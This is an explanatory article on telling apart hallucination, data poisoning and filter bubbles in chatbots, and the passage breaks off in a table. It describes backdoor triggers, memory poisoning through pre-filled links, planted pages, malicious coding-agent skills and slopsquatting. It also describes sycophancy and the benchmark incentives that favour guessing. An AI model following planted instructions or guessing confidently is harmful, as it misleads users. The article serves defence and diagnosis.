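# Hallucination, data poisoning and filter bubbles in generative AI: how to tell them apart, test for them and limit them

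## What hallucination, data poisoning and filter bubbles are

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request. The most familiar kind is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of writing how to continue a piece of text plausibly. People ask these systems serious questions. Hundreds of millions ask ChatGPT about their health and wellbeing every week, according to Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity*, a blog series on AI and digital security.

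Generative AI's answers can mislead in three ways. Hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood that the model produced without anyone planting it. Data poisoning is deliberately placing material in the data a model learns from or reads, to change what it says or does. A filter bubble is a narrowed view of the available information, produced by a system that selects or shapes content for a user. Because hallucination is a kind of output, poisoning is something a person does, and a filter bubble is a situation a user is in, one bad answer can involve two or all three. Separate tests are needed to find out which of them caused it.

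### One question, from training data to answer

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether a heat pump is worth installing in an old house. Much of what shapes the reply happened months earlier.

The model was first pretrained, which means it learned to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large collection of text. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers scrape this text from wherever they can find it, and there is too much for anyone to read through. Hallucination originates in pretraining because the model learns what a sentence about a home-heating grant usually looks like, with the name of a scheme and an amount of money, more reliably than it learns which grants exist. It can then produce a well-formed sentence about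 a grant that no government ever offered.

Attackers can also poison pretraining data. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself. NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content. A heat pump maker, for example, could fill them with praise for its own brand.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Given the homeowner's question, it might add three more questions, as if from a web forum. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of ideal replies. People then compare replies, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which reply a person would prefer. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant toward replies that the second model scores highly. They also use automatic rewards, such as a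 reward for code that runs.

The assistant's behavior depends partly on what raters reward. If they prefer a definite answer to an admission of ignorance, the assistant will seldom abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know") and will guess instead. If they enjoy hearing that they are right, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Poisoning can also enter at this stage, since developers may gather examples and ratings from many people, some of whom could submit bad ones on purpose.

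By the time the homeowner asks the question, the model's training data is out of date and prices have changed. Many assistants therefore use retrieval, which means the system fetches documents or web pages when someone asks a question so that the model can answer from them. All three failures can occur at this step. The model may hallucinate by misreporting a page. Someone may have planted the page to poison the answer, and it may contain commands as well as lies, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The system also fetches only a handful of pages out of thousands, so the rule for selecting them can create a filter bubble by determining what the homeowner never sees.

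Some assistants also have a memory of notes about a user or past tasks, which the system feeds back to the model in later sessions. For example, the note "wants to cut carbon emissions" may help, or it may tilt every later answer about heating in one direction and so create a filter bubble. An attacker can poison the memory by inserting a false note. A figure hallucinated in an old answer can also be stored there and later look like a fact about the user's house.

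The model now writes its reply one token at a time, using the question, the fetched pages, the notes and any relevant information stored in its parameters. The homeowner sees a few smooth paragraphs that blend these sources, usually without their provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and how it was changed.

### Where the word hallucination comes from

In computer vision around 2000, "hallucination" meant filling in detail that a blurry image lacked. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) point out in *AI Hallucinations* that researchers then regarded it as an asset. The word took on a negative meaning when it was applied to machines that generate text. By 2017, machine translation specialists were using it to describe output that read fluently but had nothing to do with the original sentence.

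Research on automatic summaries defined hallucination more exactly. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give what they call the standard definition: "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives the date as 2021, the hallucination is intrinsic. A true sentence in a summary can therefore be a hallucination if the article does not include it. Ji and colleagues accept this, and distinguish "faithfulness" (to the source) from "factuality" (truth about the world).

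A chatbot often has no source document, so the meaning of "hallucination" drifted toward factual error. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the trouble this causes. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, along with a question about where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies factual questions might call it correct.

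Their remedy is to make the evaluator define in advance what counts as true. The evaluator names a reference world (a document, a database, the real world), states how much of it is relevant to the question, and sets a policy for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". The evaluator then splits the output y into separate factual claims, C(y), and a truth function T marks each claim c as true, false or unknown for the input x. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one c in C(y). For example, an answer naming Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, counts as a hallucination even if everything it says about Murakami's novels is right. A claim marked unknown does not count, which makes this definition narrower than the older notion of extrinsic hallucination.

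The formula applies wherever the falsehood came from, so it covers a model that repeats a planted lie as well as one that makes up a falsehood. Telling hallucination from poisoning therefore requires a further condition, usually the absence of intent. *Risks and Unknowns*, a guide from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, calls hallucination unintentional. The definition used from here on adds that nobody planted the falsehood.

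The definition also includes "confidently stated", which makes calibration relevant. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model attaches 70% confidence to each of a thousand claims and about 700 are true, it is well calibrated at that level, even though about 300 are wrong. A false guess does less harm when it is marked as a guess than when it is stated as fact.

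Many people dislike the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues collected 333 papers that define it and found no consistent meaning. They also report objections from psychiatry that an AI system has no senses and so cannot misperceive anything, and that the metaphor associates a machine's faults with people who have schizophrenia. Suggested replacements include "fabrication" and "confabulation", although the latter is also linked to mental illness, and Access Now prefers "failed approximations". None has caught on, and readers will meet "hallucination" in the research, the news and the law reports, so there is little point in avoiding it.

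### Poisoning, and data that is merely bad

Data poisoning comes from computer security. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, dates the earliest poisoning attacks to 2006–2010 and describes one on spam filters that learn from the mail they process. The attacker sends spam containing many words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate messages.

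Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning attacks into three types by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall performance. A targeted attack causes errors on a few chosen inputs without affecting general performance. A backdoor attack uses poisoned data to teach the model hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a picture for an image classifier, or an odd phrase in a question for a chatbot. Testing the model without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor.

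Attackers have poisoned training data outside the laboratory. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from the people who talked to it. Users taught it offensive language, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. NIST reports that at about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter.

Security specialists define data poisoning more narrowly than the definition above. NIST uses the term only for attacks in which someone controls part of the *training* data. It classes a doctored web page that a chatbot fetches while answering as indirect prompt injection. The distinction is useful to engineers, who have to defend against the two attacks differently, but not to the homeowner, whose answer changed because someone planted a claim for that purpose. The wider sense of "poisoning" therefore covers training data,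 retrieved pages and stored memory.

Most bad data, however, is not planted deliberately. Collections of text have gaps, out-of-date pages, honest mistakes, prejudices and jokes. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats this as hallucination. The case is hard to classify because a person did write the false story, but to amuse readers rather than to influence Google's software. By contrast, Cinà and colleagues mention extremists who set out to corrupt Google's image search by labeling pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers".

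The difference lies in purpose, which often can't be determined from the text alone. A careless blogger might overstate the savings from a heat pump in the same words as a manufacturer who hopes that a chatbot will quote the page.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Eli Pariser, an American activist and entrepreneur, popularized the term "filter bubble" with the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, about personalized search results and social media feeds. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser described a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". A site records what a person clicks on and what similar people like, predicts what that person will want next, and shows them more of it. Two people who searched Google for "BP" could get different results, with one seeing investment news about the oil company and the other seeing news about its oil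 spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

People have always picked newspapers that suit them. In *Cause for Concern*, a book extract published in Outlook Business, Pariser argues that filter bubbles were new because each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. A viewer of a partisan channel at least knows that it is partisan and shares it with other viewers.

Writers often use "echo chamber" to mean the same thing as "filter bubble". The article *Filter bubble*, on the website of the journal *Internet Policy Review*, finds that Pariser never clearly defined "filter bubble" and that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose 2001 book introduced "echo chamber", was no clearer about that term. The Reuters Institute's research review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, draws the most useful distinction. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly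 meet views they already hold, whatever the reason, which may well be their own preference. In a filter bubble, a system has narrowed what people see without any active choice on their part. Someone who chooses to read three newspapers of the same party is in an echo chamber but not a filter bubble.

Pariser was writing about ranked lists, where a reader can still find a low-ranked page by scrolling down. A chatbot writes one answer, so the reader doesn't see what it leaves out. It can also narrow what people see without knowing anything about them. If everyone who asks about heat pumps gets the same few arguments in the same phrasing, variety falls across the whole population, which researchers call homogenization. Pariser feared that people would each see different information, whereas homogenization leaves them all with the same narrow range of it.

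Both kinds of narrowing can happen without a false statement, so tests of accuracy do not detect filter bubbles. Suppose the assistant, working from its note about carbon emissions, tells the homeowner that a heat pump delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity, that old houses can run on one, and that some owners save money. All of this is true, but the answer leaves out that some old houses first need larger radiators or better insulation, at a cost that could decide whether the homeowner buys a heat pump. A fact-checker would find no errors, and the formula of Liu and colleagues would not flag the answer either, because it tests only for false claims in the output and has no term for missing ones.

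Every answer leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. An omission is a concern when the way the system selects information excludes something that would have mattered to the decision.

### Data integrity and trust

Data integrity is the condition of data that is accurate, complete and not altered without authority. It is one of the three standard goals of computer security, along with confidentiality and availability. Data poisoning damages integrity directly. A hallucination damages it once somebody copies the falsehood into a record that others rely on, as lawyers have done by citing nonexistent cases in court filings. A filter bubble threatens completeness, because a report compiled from one-sided answers may contain no errors and still be incomplete. When security papers describe "integrity violations" by an attacker, they usually mean that the system misbehaves, for example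 by producing the output the attacker wanted, rather than that records are damaged.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an answer without checking it. It is well placed when it matches how reliable the system is, so people can trust a system too much or too little. A homeowner who budgets around an invented grant has trusted the chatbot too much. Another homeowner, who was misled once and now ignores everything the chatbot says, including a correct warning that the old radiators are too small, trusts it too little. This second mistake is harder to notice because nobody records the good advice that people ignore.

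Reliability also varies with the question. The same assistant might be dependable on how a heat pump works but poor on this year's local subsidies, in which case the homeowner should trust it on the first and look up the second. The wording is little help in judging which answer is reliable, because the one about subsidies will probably be phrased just as confidently.

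## How to tell which of the three produced a bad answer

Hallucination, data poisoning and filter bubbles produce bad answers that look much the same. The three causes differ in how the fault entered the system and in what happens when someone asks the question again.

| | Hallucination | Data poisoning | Filter bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model fills a gap with something plausible | Someone places material where the model will learn from it or read it | The system selects too narrow a part of what people know |
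| Intent | None | Deliberate | Usually none; a side effect of choosing what seems relevant |
| Point of entry | Training, or the moment of writing, when the model misreports a page | Training data, fetched pages or stored memory | The choice of pages, stored memory, or habits from post-training |
| Is the content false? | Yes | Usually, though planted praise can be true | Often not; the trouble is what is missing |
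| How the fault shows | Details often change between tries, and no source supports them | The same claim keeps coming back and leads to a page, a note or a trigger | Answers differ between users or wordings, or everyone gets the same few sources |
| Who can see it | Anyone who looks up the claim | Users can find a planted page or note; only the developer can search the training data | Hardly anyone from a single answer; it takes a comparison of many |
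| Remedy that fits | Let the model abstain, and check its claims against sources | Remove the planted material and control who can add more | Widen the range of sources, and clear or switch off memory |

### One wrong phone number, four checks

Suppose a customer wants a refund from an airline and asks a chatbot for the support number. The chatbot gives a number ending in 0142, with two links. The number on the customer's ticket is different.

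The customer checked the ticket instead of just asking the chatbot whether the number was right, which matters because a chatbot can confirm a wrong answer. In 2024 a man found a suspicious Facebook helpline number through Google and pasted it into Meta's own chatbot. Willison (2024) reports on a programming blog that the chatbot said the number was genuine, when it belonged to a scammer. The case involved both a scammer's number on the web and a hallucinated confirmation of it.

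The customer saves the exact question, the answer and the links, then asks the same question ten more times with web search off. Each try needs a new chat, because the model would otherwise read the earlier answer and copy it. Suppose the chatbot declines to answer four times and gives five different numbers in the other six tries, none of them ending in 0142. Answers this varied suggest that the model is making them up. It would have hallucinated a number without web search, but 0142 came from somewhere else.

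If 0142 had come back all ten times, the customer would have learned less, because a stable answer is weak evidence of planting. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) studied how coding models invent the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers download by name. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same invented name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had planted any of these names.

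Getting the same wrong number in all ten tries is only weak evidence that it was planted. Suppose that 10% of wrong numbers are planted, that a planted number comes back in all ten tries 95% of the time, and that an invented one does so 43% of the time, as the package names did. The chance that a wrong number that comes back in all ten tries was planted is then 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.387), or about 20%, which is only double the chance before the test.

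Next the customer turns search back on, gets 0142 again, and opens both links. One leads to the airline's contact page, which has the correct number. The other leads to a PDF on a university website, titled "How do I speak to someone at" followed by the airline's name, which contains 0142. If neither page had contained 0142, the likely cause would have been hallucination, made more credible by real links. If the second link had led to an old travel blog with the airline's former number, the cause would have been bad data that nobody planted.

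ZeroFox, a security company, found dozens of PDFs like this one on genuine university and government sites. The people behind them had also posted to forums such as Goodreads. One number appeared in several of these places, and Gemini presented it as a legitimate contact. Five pages with the same number may therefore be one person's work. Gizmodo describes similar findings by another security company, Aurascape, about Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) covers a campaign known as Dark Sourcery that also puts false email addresses and links into chatbot answers. A news report of a wrong number doesn't always establish the cause, though. Android Authority (2025) reported that AI Overviews had sent people to scammers, but you need the source page to see how the number got into the answer.

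A link to a page is not quite proof that the page shaped the answer. The customer can test this by telling the chatbot to use only the airline's own website. If 0142 disappears from the answer, the PDF was very probably responsible.

The customer then turns memory off, rewords the question, and asks a colleague to try from another account. Each version needs several tries, since answers also vary by chance. The colleague gets 0142 too, so the fault doesn't lie in the customer's account. In a filter bubble, the chatbot might instead have given the customer a genuine number for business travelers, because it had stored a note that the customer runs a small firm, while the colleague got the general line. Or everyone might have received the number of the same commercial directory, however they worded the question, because the search never fetched the airline's own page. Researchers make such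 comparisons systematically with paired profiles that differ in a single detail.

A fault that disappears when memory is off may look like personalization but be the result of an attack. Microsoft (2026) describes links that open an assistant with an instruction already typed in, so that one click can plant a note in its memory. Hidden instructions in a document, an email or a web page can do the same. To tell whether this has happened, the customer would have to read the stored notes and work out where each one came from. An instruction such as "always recommend this helpline" probably didn't come from the customer, unlike a fact such as "runs a small firm".

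Finally, the customer changes one part of the question at a time to see whether the answer depends on a particular phrase, which can be a sign of a backdoor. "How do I speak to someone at" brings up 0142 almost every time, while "refund phone number" brings up the airline's real line. But no wording produces 0142 with search off. The search fetches the PDF because its title matches the phrase. If the phrase had worked with search and memory both off, the customer would have had good reason to report a possible backdoor to the developer, since only the developer can examine the training data.

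In this case the bad answer came from poisoning through a fetched page, so retraining the model would not help. The university should delete the file, and the chatbot's provider should stop treating an uploaded PDF as an authority on an airline's phone number.

### Where the checks mislead

Real cases are seldom this clear, and people are most likely to overrate the check of asking again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave models trivia and science questions and had them answer each question they got wrong 15 more times. If all the answers meant the same thing, the researchers called the error self-consistent. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between tries, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly with model size. If that pattern continues, asking again will catch a shrinking share of mistakes.

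Automated versions of the check also miss errors that a model repeats consistently. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. On science questions put to a small Llama model, it scored 0.88 at telling right answers from errors that varied, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.46 at telling right answers from errors that the model repeated.

Text written in good faith can also produce this kind of error. If the airline changed its number three years ago and a hundred travel sites still list the old one, the chatbot may give the old number on every try, and the pages will support it, just as they would support a planted number. Tan and colleagues suspect that common misconceptions in training data cause some self-consistent errors, but they did not test this.

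Asking another company's model the same question is a useful extra check. On questions where one Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the customer knows to look further. Agreement is less informative because both may have learned from the same mistaken pages.

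Repeating a question is also a reliable test only if the same model answers each time. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models, including one that DeepSeek offered under a general name. It was nominally version 3.2, but some responses carried the identifier of a version 4 model. A user who gets a different answer on another day may therefore be seeing the effect of a model update.

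Opening the cited pages can also mislead, because a machine may have written them. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, a security company, came across references to a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. A language model had apparently combined two real names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. DZone, a site for software developers, reports that the name then spread to 237 code repositories within weeks, as people copied and modified instruction files for coding agents. Anyone tracing it would have found hundreds of places that used it and might well have concluded that someone was spreading it deliberately.

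Respectable publishers can also repeat such inventions. Aikido reports that Alibaba copied an invented installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects. A researcher, Lanyado, had already registered a harmless package under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. *New sources of inaccuracy?* points out that machine-made errors can also enter the training data of later models. Once a hallucination has been published, a user who opens that source sees what looks like confirmation.

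Sometimes there is no other page to compare. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers on contested topics, and about seven in ten of those answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Someone planted many of those claims, and the chatbots also drew on a narrow set of sources because few others existed. Switching from one chatbot to the other wouldn't have exposed the problem, because both repeated such claims.

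All four checks fail on a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Suppose the trigger was odd punctuation in the customer's first question, and the customer typed the question more neatly on every later try. The wrong number would never reappear, and the customer would mistake it for a chance hallucination. Searching blindly for the trigger is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>15</sup> different three-token phrases. The best lead is an exact copy of the original question, including its punctuation.

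### Invented package names

In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker exploits software package names that coding models hallucinate. Programmers usually install packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can upload code under an unused name. The attacker asks coding models many ordinary questions, notes which packages in the answers don't exist, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. Later, a programmer gets the same invented name from a model and installs the attacker's code. Churilov estimates that a large search for suitable names costs about $1,160 in model fees, and uploading is free.

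Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 pieces of code, and the researchers counted 205,474 different packages that did not exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, while open models, whose weights anyone can download, invented 21.7%. Churilov put the same questions to five models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. DeepSeek's model, the only open one of the five, did about as well as the others.

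The rate for the best models has therefore barely changed in two years. Churilov checked every doubtful name against the live registries. Earlier versions of the paper had counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write "import yaml". Correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

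All five models invented the same 104 package names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for about 42% of all the times a model recommended a package that did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names came from only one model each, which suggests that checking with a second model would catch most of them. The shared names make this check weaker for the inventions programmers are most likely to see. Churilov suggests that tutorials that use informal names for packages may have taught several models the same mistake.

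Attackers have been slow to use these names. Within roughly six months, about 1% of them (25 of 2,282) had gained a real package, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered names on it at about the same rate (1 of 104) as the others (24 of 2,178). The comparison was too small to rule out a moderate effect from publishing the list. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

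Registries' logs are useful evidence of demand because they record every request for a missing package. But Nesbitt (2025), writing about the same attack, reports hearing those logs called "toxic waste", because an attacker could also use them to choose which names to register.

When an attacker registers a malicious package under a name that a model invented, the model's mistake is still a hallucination, because the attacker put nothing into its training data or any page it read. Once the package exists, though, a coding agent that searches the web may find its page and rely on its description, in which case the attacker is poisoning what the model reads. Checking whether the package exists then no longer reveals that the name was invented. A better test is to compare dates. If models were recommending the name before anybody registered it, they invented it.

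*Trust Me, Import This* describes an attack in which someone chooses a package name first, then uses a malicious "skill", an add-on for a coding agent, to make the model recommend it. If the attacker hasn't yet registered the package, the programmer sees a nonexistent name, just as with an ordinary hallucination. The programmer can tell them apart by removing the skill and asking again several times. A name that depends on the skill should disappear, while a hallucinated one may well appear again.

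### The chat-chamber experiment

Hallucination and filter bubbles can also occur together. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 people in India and Ireland to find out about elected LGBTQIA+ politicians; 59 used ChatGPT 3.5 and 55 used Google. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022 and its training data ended in September 2021, so its error rates are no guide to current chatbots.

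| Question about LGBTQIA+ representatives | Correct with ChatGPT 3.5 | Correct with Google |
|---|---|---|
| India: state assemblies | 3 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| India: national parliament | 12 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| India: village councils | 0 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Ireland: county councils | 0 of 34 | 16 of 30 |
| Ireland: national parliament | 1 of 34 | 18 of 30 |
| Ireland: European Parliament | 1 of 34 | 9 of 30 |
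| Ireland: prime minister or deputy | 8 of 34 | 18 of 30 |

The experiment also tested whether the chatbot repeated its answers, because 25 people in India asked it much the same question. It told 16 of them that India had never elected an openly LGBTQIA+ member to a state assembly. It gave six others invented names and three the correct answer, Shabnam Mausi, who held office from 1998 to 2003. The most common false answer was therefore fairly stable, though there was no sign that anyone had planted it.

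One possible explanation is a gap in the training data. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier research on a large text collection whose makers filtered out gay and lesbian content because they assumed words such as "queer" were offensive. If ChatGPT's data had a similar gap, narrow data led to a false statement, but the experiment could not test that.

In the Irish results, ChatGPT often told people to consult official websites or LGBTQIA+ organizations. The researchers rightly counted this as a failure to answer, but it is abstention, not hallucination. The low scores in the table include both abstentions and hallucinations.

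Jacob and colleagues then interviewed 23 of the participants. Only 2 of the 11 ChatGPT users had verified what they found, compared with 10 of the 12 Google users. Several ChatGPT users had accepted false answers because the answers seemed to fit what they expected. One was told that India's parliament had four openly LGBTQIA+ members and found this normal, given growing acceptance locally. The researchers use the term "chat-chamber" for cases where a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer that agrees with their views and the person accepts it without checking. They place it between an echo chamber and a filter bubble.

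The evidence for hallucination is strong, and the interviews make it plausible that people did not check the answers, though the groups were small and the interviewees had volunteered. The comparison also favors Google somewhat, because a list of links makes people open several sites before they have an answer. The evidence for a filter bubble is much weaker. The researchers acknowledge that their participants largely sympathized with the subject, so nobody knows whether ChatGPT would have told people with opposing views something different. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the same questions, in the same words, from accounts with different histories.

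## Why language models state falsehoods with confidence

In the chat-chamber experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 made up politicians when it could have declined to answer. Newer models do the same with other facts. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to reply only if it knew. On three tries it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

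Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods likely even when every sentence in the training data is true. They also argue that post-training fails to remove these falsehoods because most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses gets a higher score. They published this explanation as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Much later work builds on or disputes their explanation.

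### Judging an answer and producing one

The argument about pretraining starts with a quiz in which the task is to mark each text valid or invalid. The quiz draws on all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half the items come from V, in the same proportions as in the source of the training data, and the other half are picked at random from E.

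Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to mark a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Let m be the share of the quiz that this rule gets wrong, and let g be the share of errors among the texts that the model itself produces. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper is:

g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

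If we ignore the two corrections at the end, the model produces errors at least twice as often as it misjudges items in the quiz. In this sense, generating valid text is harder than judging it.

The factor of two comes from adding up the judge's mistakes. The judge wrongly accepts errors whose probability is above the threshold. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice as much. The judge also wrongly rejects valid texts whose probability is at or below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, low-probability texts make up about as much of its output as they do of the training source. Valid texts can fill only a little of that output, because there are few of them and the model seldom produces any one of them, so the rest must be errors.

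The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For one person's birthday it is 1/364, or 2/364 if "I don't know" also counts as valid. For a true-or-false question it is 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound, but Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple-choice questions.

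The second correction, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how much of the model's output lies above the threshold and how much of the training source does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the gap were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would improve the model's text predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to improve those predictions.

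For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge marks every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the quiz, so m is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives the model's error rate as at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

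Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, and they still conclude that a model will hallucinate. Removing every poisoned page would therefore not stop hallucination. Real training data also contain mistakes and planted lies, which can be expected to make it worse.

The theorem lets us explain why models produce errors by asking why they would misjudge them, a problem statisticians have studied for decades. Spelling follows patterns that can be learned, so models seldom misspell words. Counting letters is harder because models process text as tokens instead of individual letters. A model may receive DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

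OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses pet photos as an example. Given millions of labeled photos, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photo, because birthdays have no pattern to learn.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can memorize a birthday that appears in its training data, so the errors come from birthdays that don't. Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate how common these missing birthdays are. In any sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

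In their best-known example, Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 birthday mentions in a training set concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further birthday mentions from the same sources will concern people whose birthday is not in the set. If the model names a date for these people, it will almost always be wrong.

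The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, allows the model to memorize perfectly every fact it has seen once, so the result does not depend on forgetting. The unavoidable errors fall on facts the model never saw. Its output cannot depend on a date that was missing from its data, so that date might as well be drawn at random after training, and no training method can prepare the model for it.

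The full result, Theorem 3, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

g ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term containing N allows for chance in which facts the training data include. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, and with a billion it is about half a point. For a perfectly calibrated model and an s of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate on birthdays is under 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

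Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that does about as well as the theorem allows. It memorizes every answer in its data and, when it answers a question about an unseen fact, picks a date at random. For facts of this kind, the share seen once is therefore both a lower limit on a calibrated model's error rate and close to the best rate such a model can achieve.

By contrast, the name of a country's capital appears many times in the training data, so s is close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other articles, so few references should appear only once, yet models often make up false ones. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the number of times a fact appears is only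 part of the explanation.

The setting is also artificial. Every question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to any other answer, and can be written in only one way. In this setting, people also ask the model the same mix of questions that appears in its training data. In practice, facts often come with clues (a person's first name gives some idea of when they were born), and people may ask a chatbot quite different questions from those in its data.

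Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of the result, without questions or abstentions. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested that version on very simple models in which each item depends only on the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film facts and varied the share that appeared once. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share of facts that appeared once, which the theorem allows because miscalibration rose too.

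Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on made-up biographies and repeated some biographies to damage the models' calibration. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training made one model, T5-Small, overconfident about those biographies. It hallucinated about 40% less, and its accuracy when prompted for particular facts changed little. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, though early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The experiments support the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination, but models this small cannot show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

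### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

People rarely use a pretrained model directly. Post-training reduces some falsehoods, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to train models to do this.

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if the guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This also applies to a model that can search the web, whenever its search finds nothing useful.

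Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, to see how common this kind of scoring is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a 10-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some factual errors, so an invented answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

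They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
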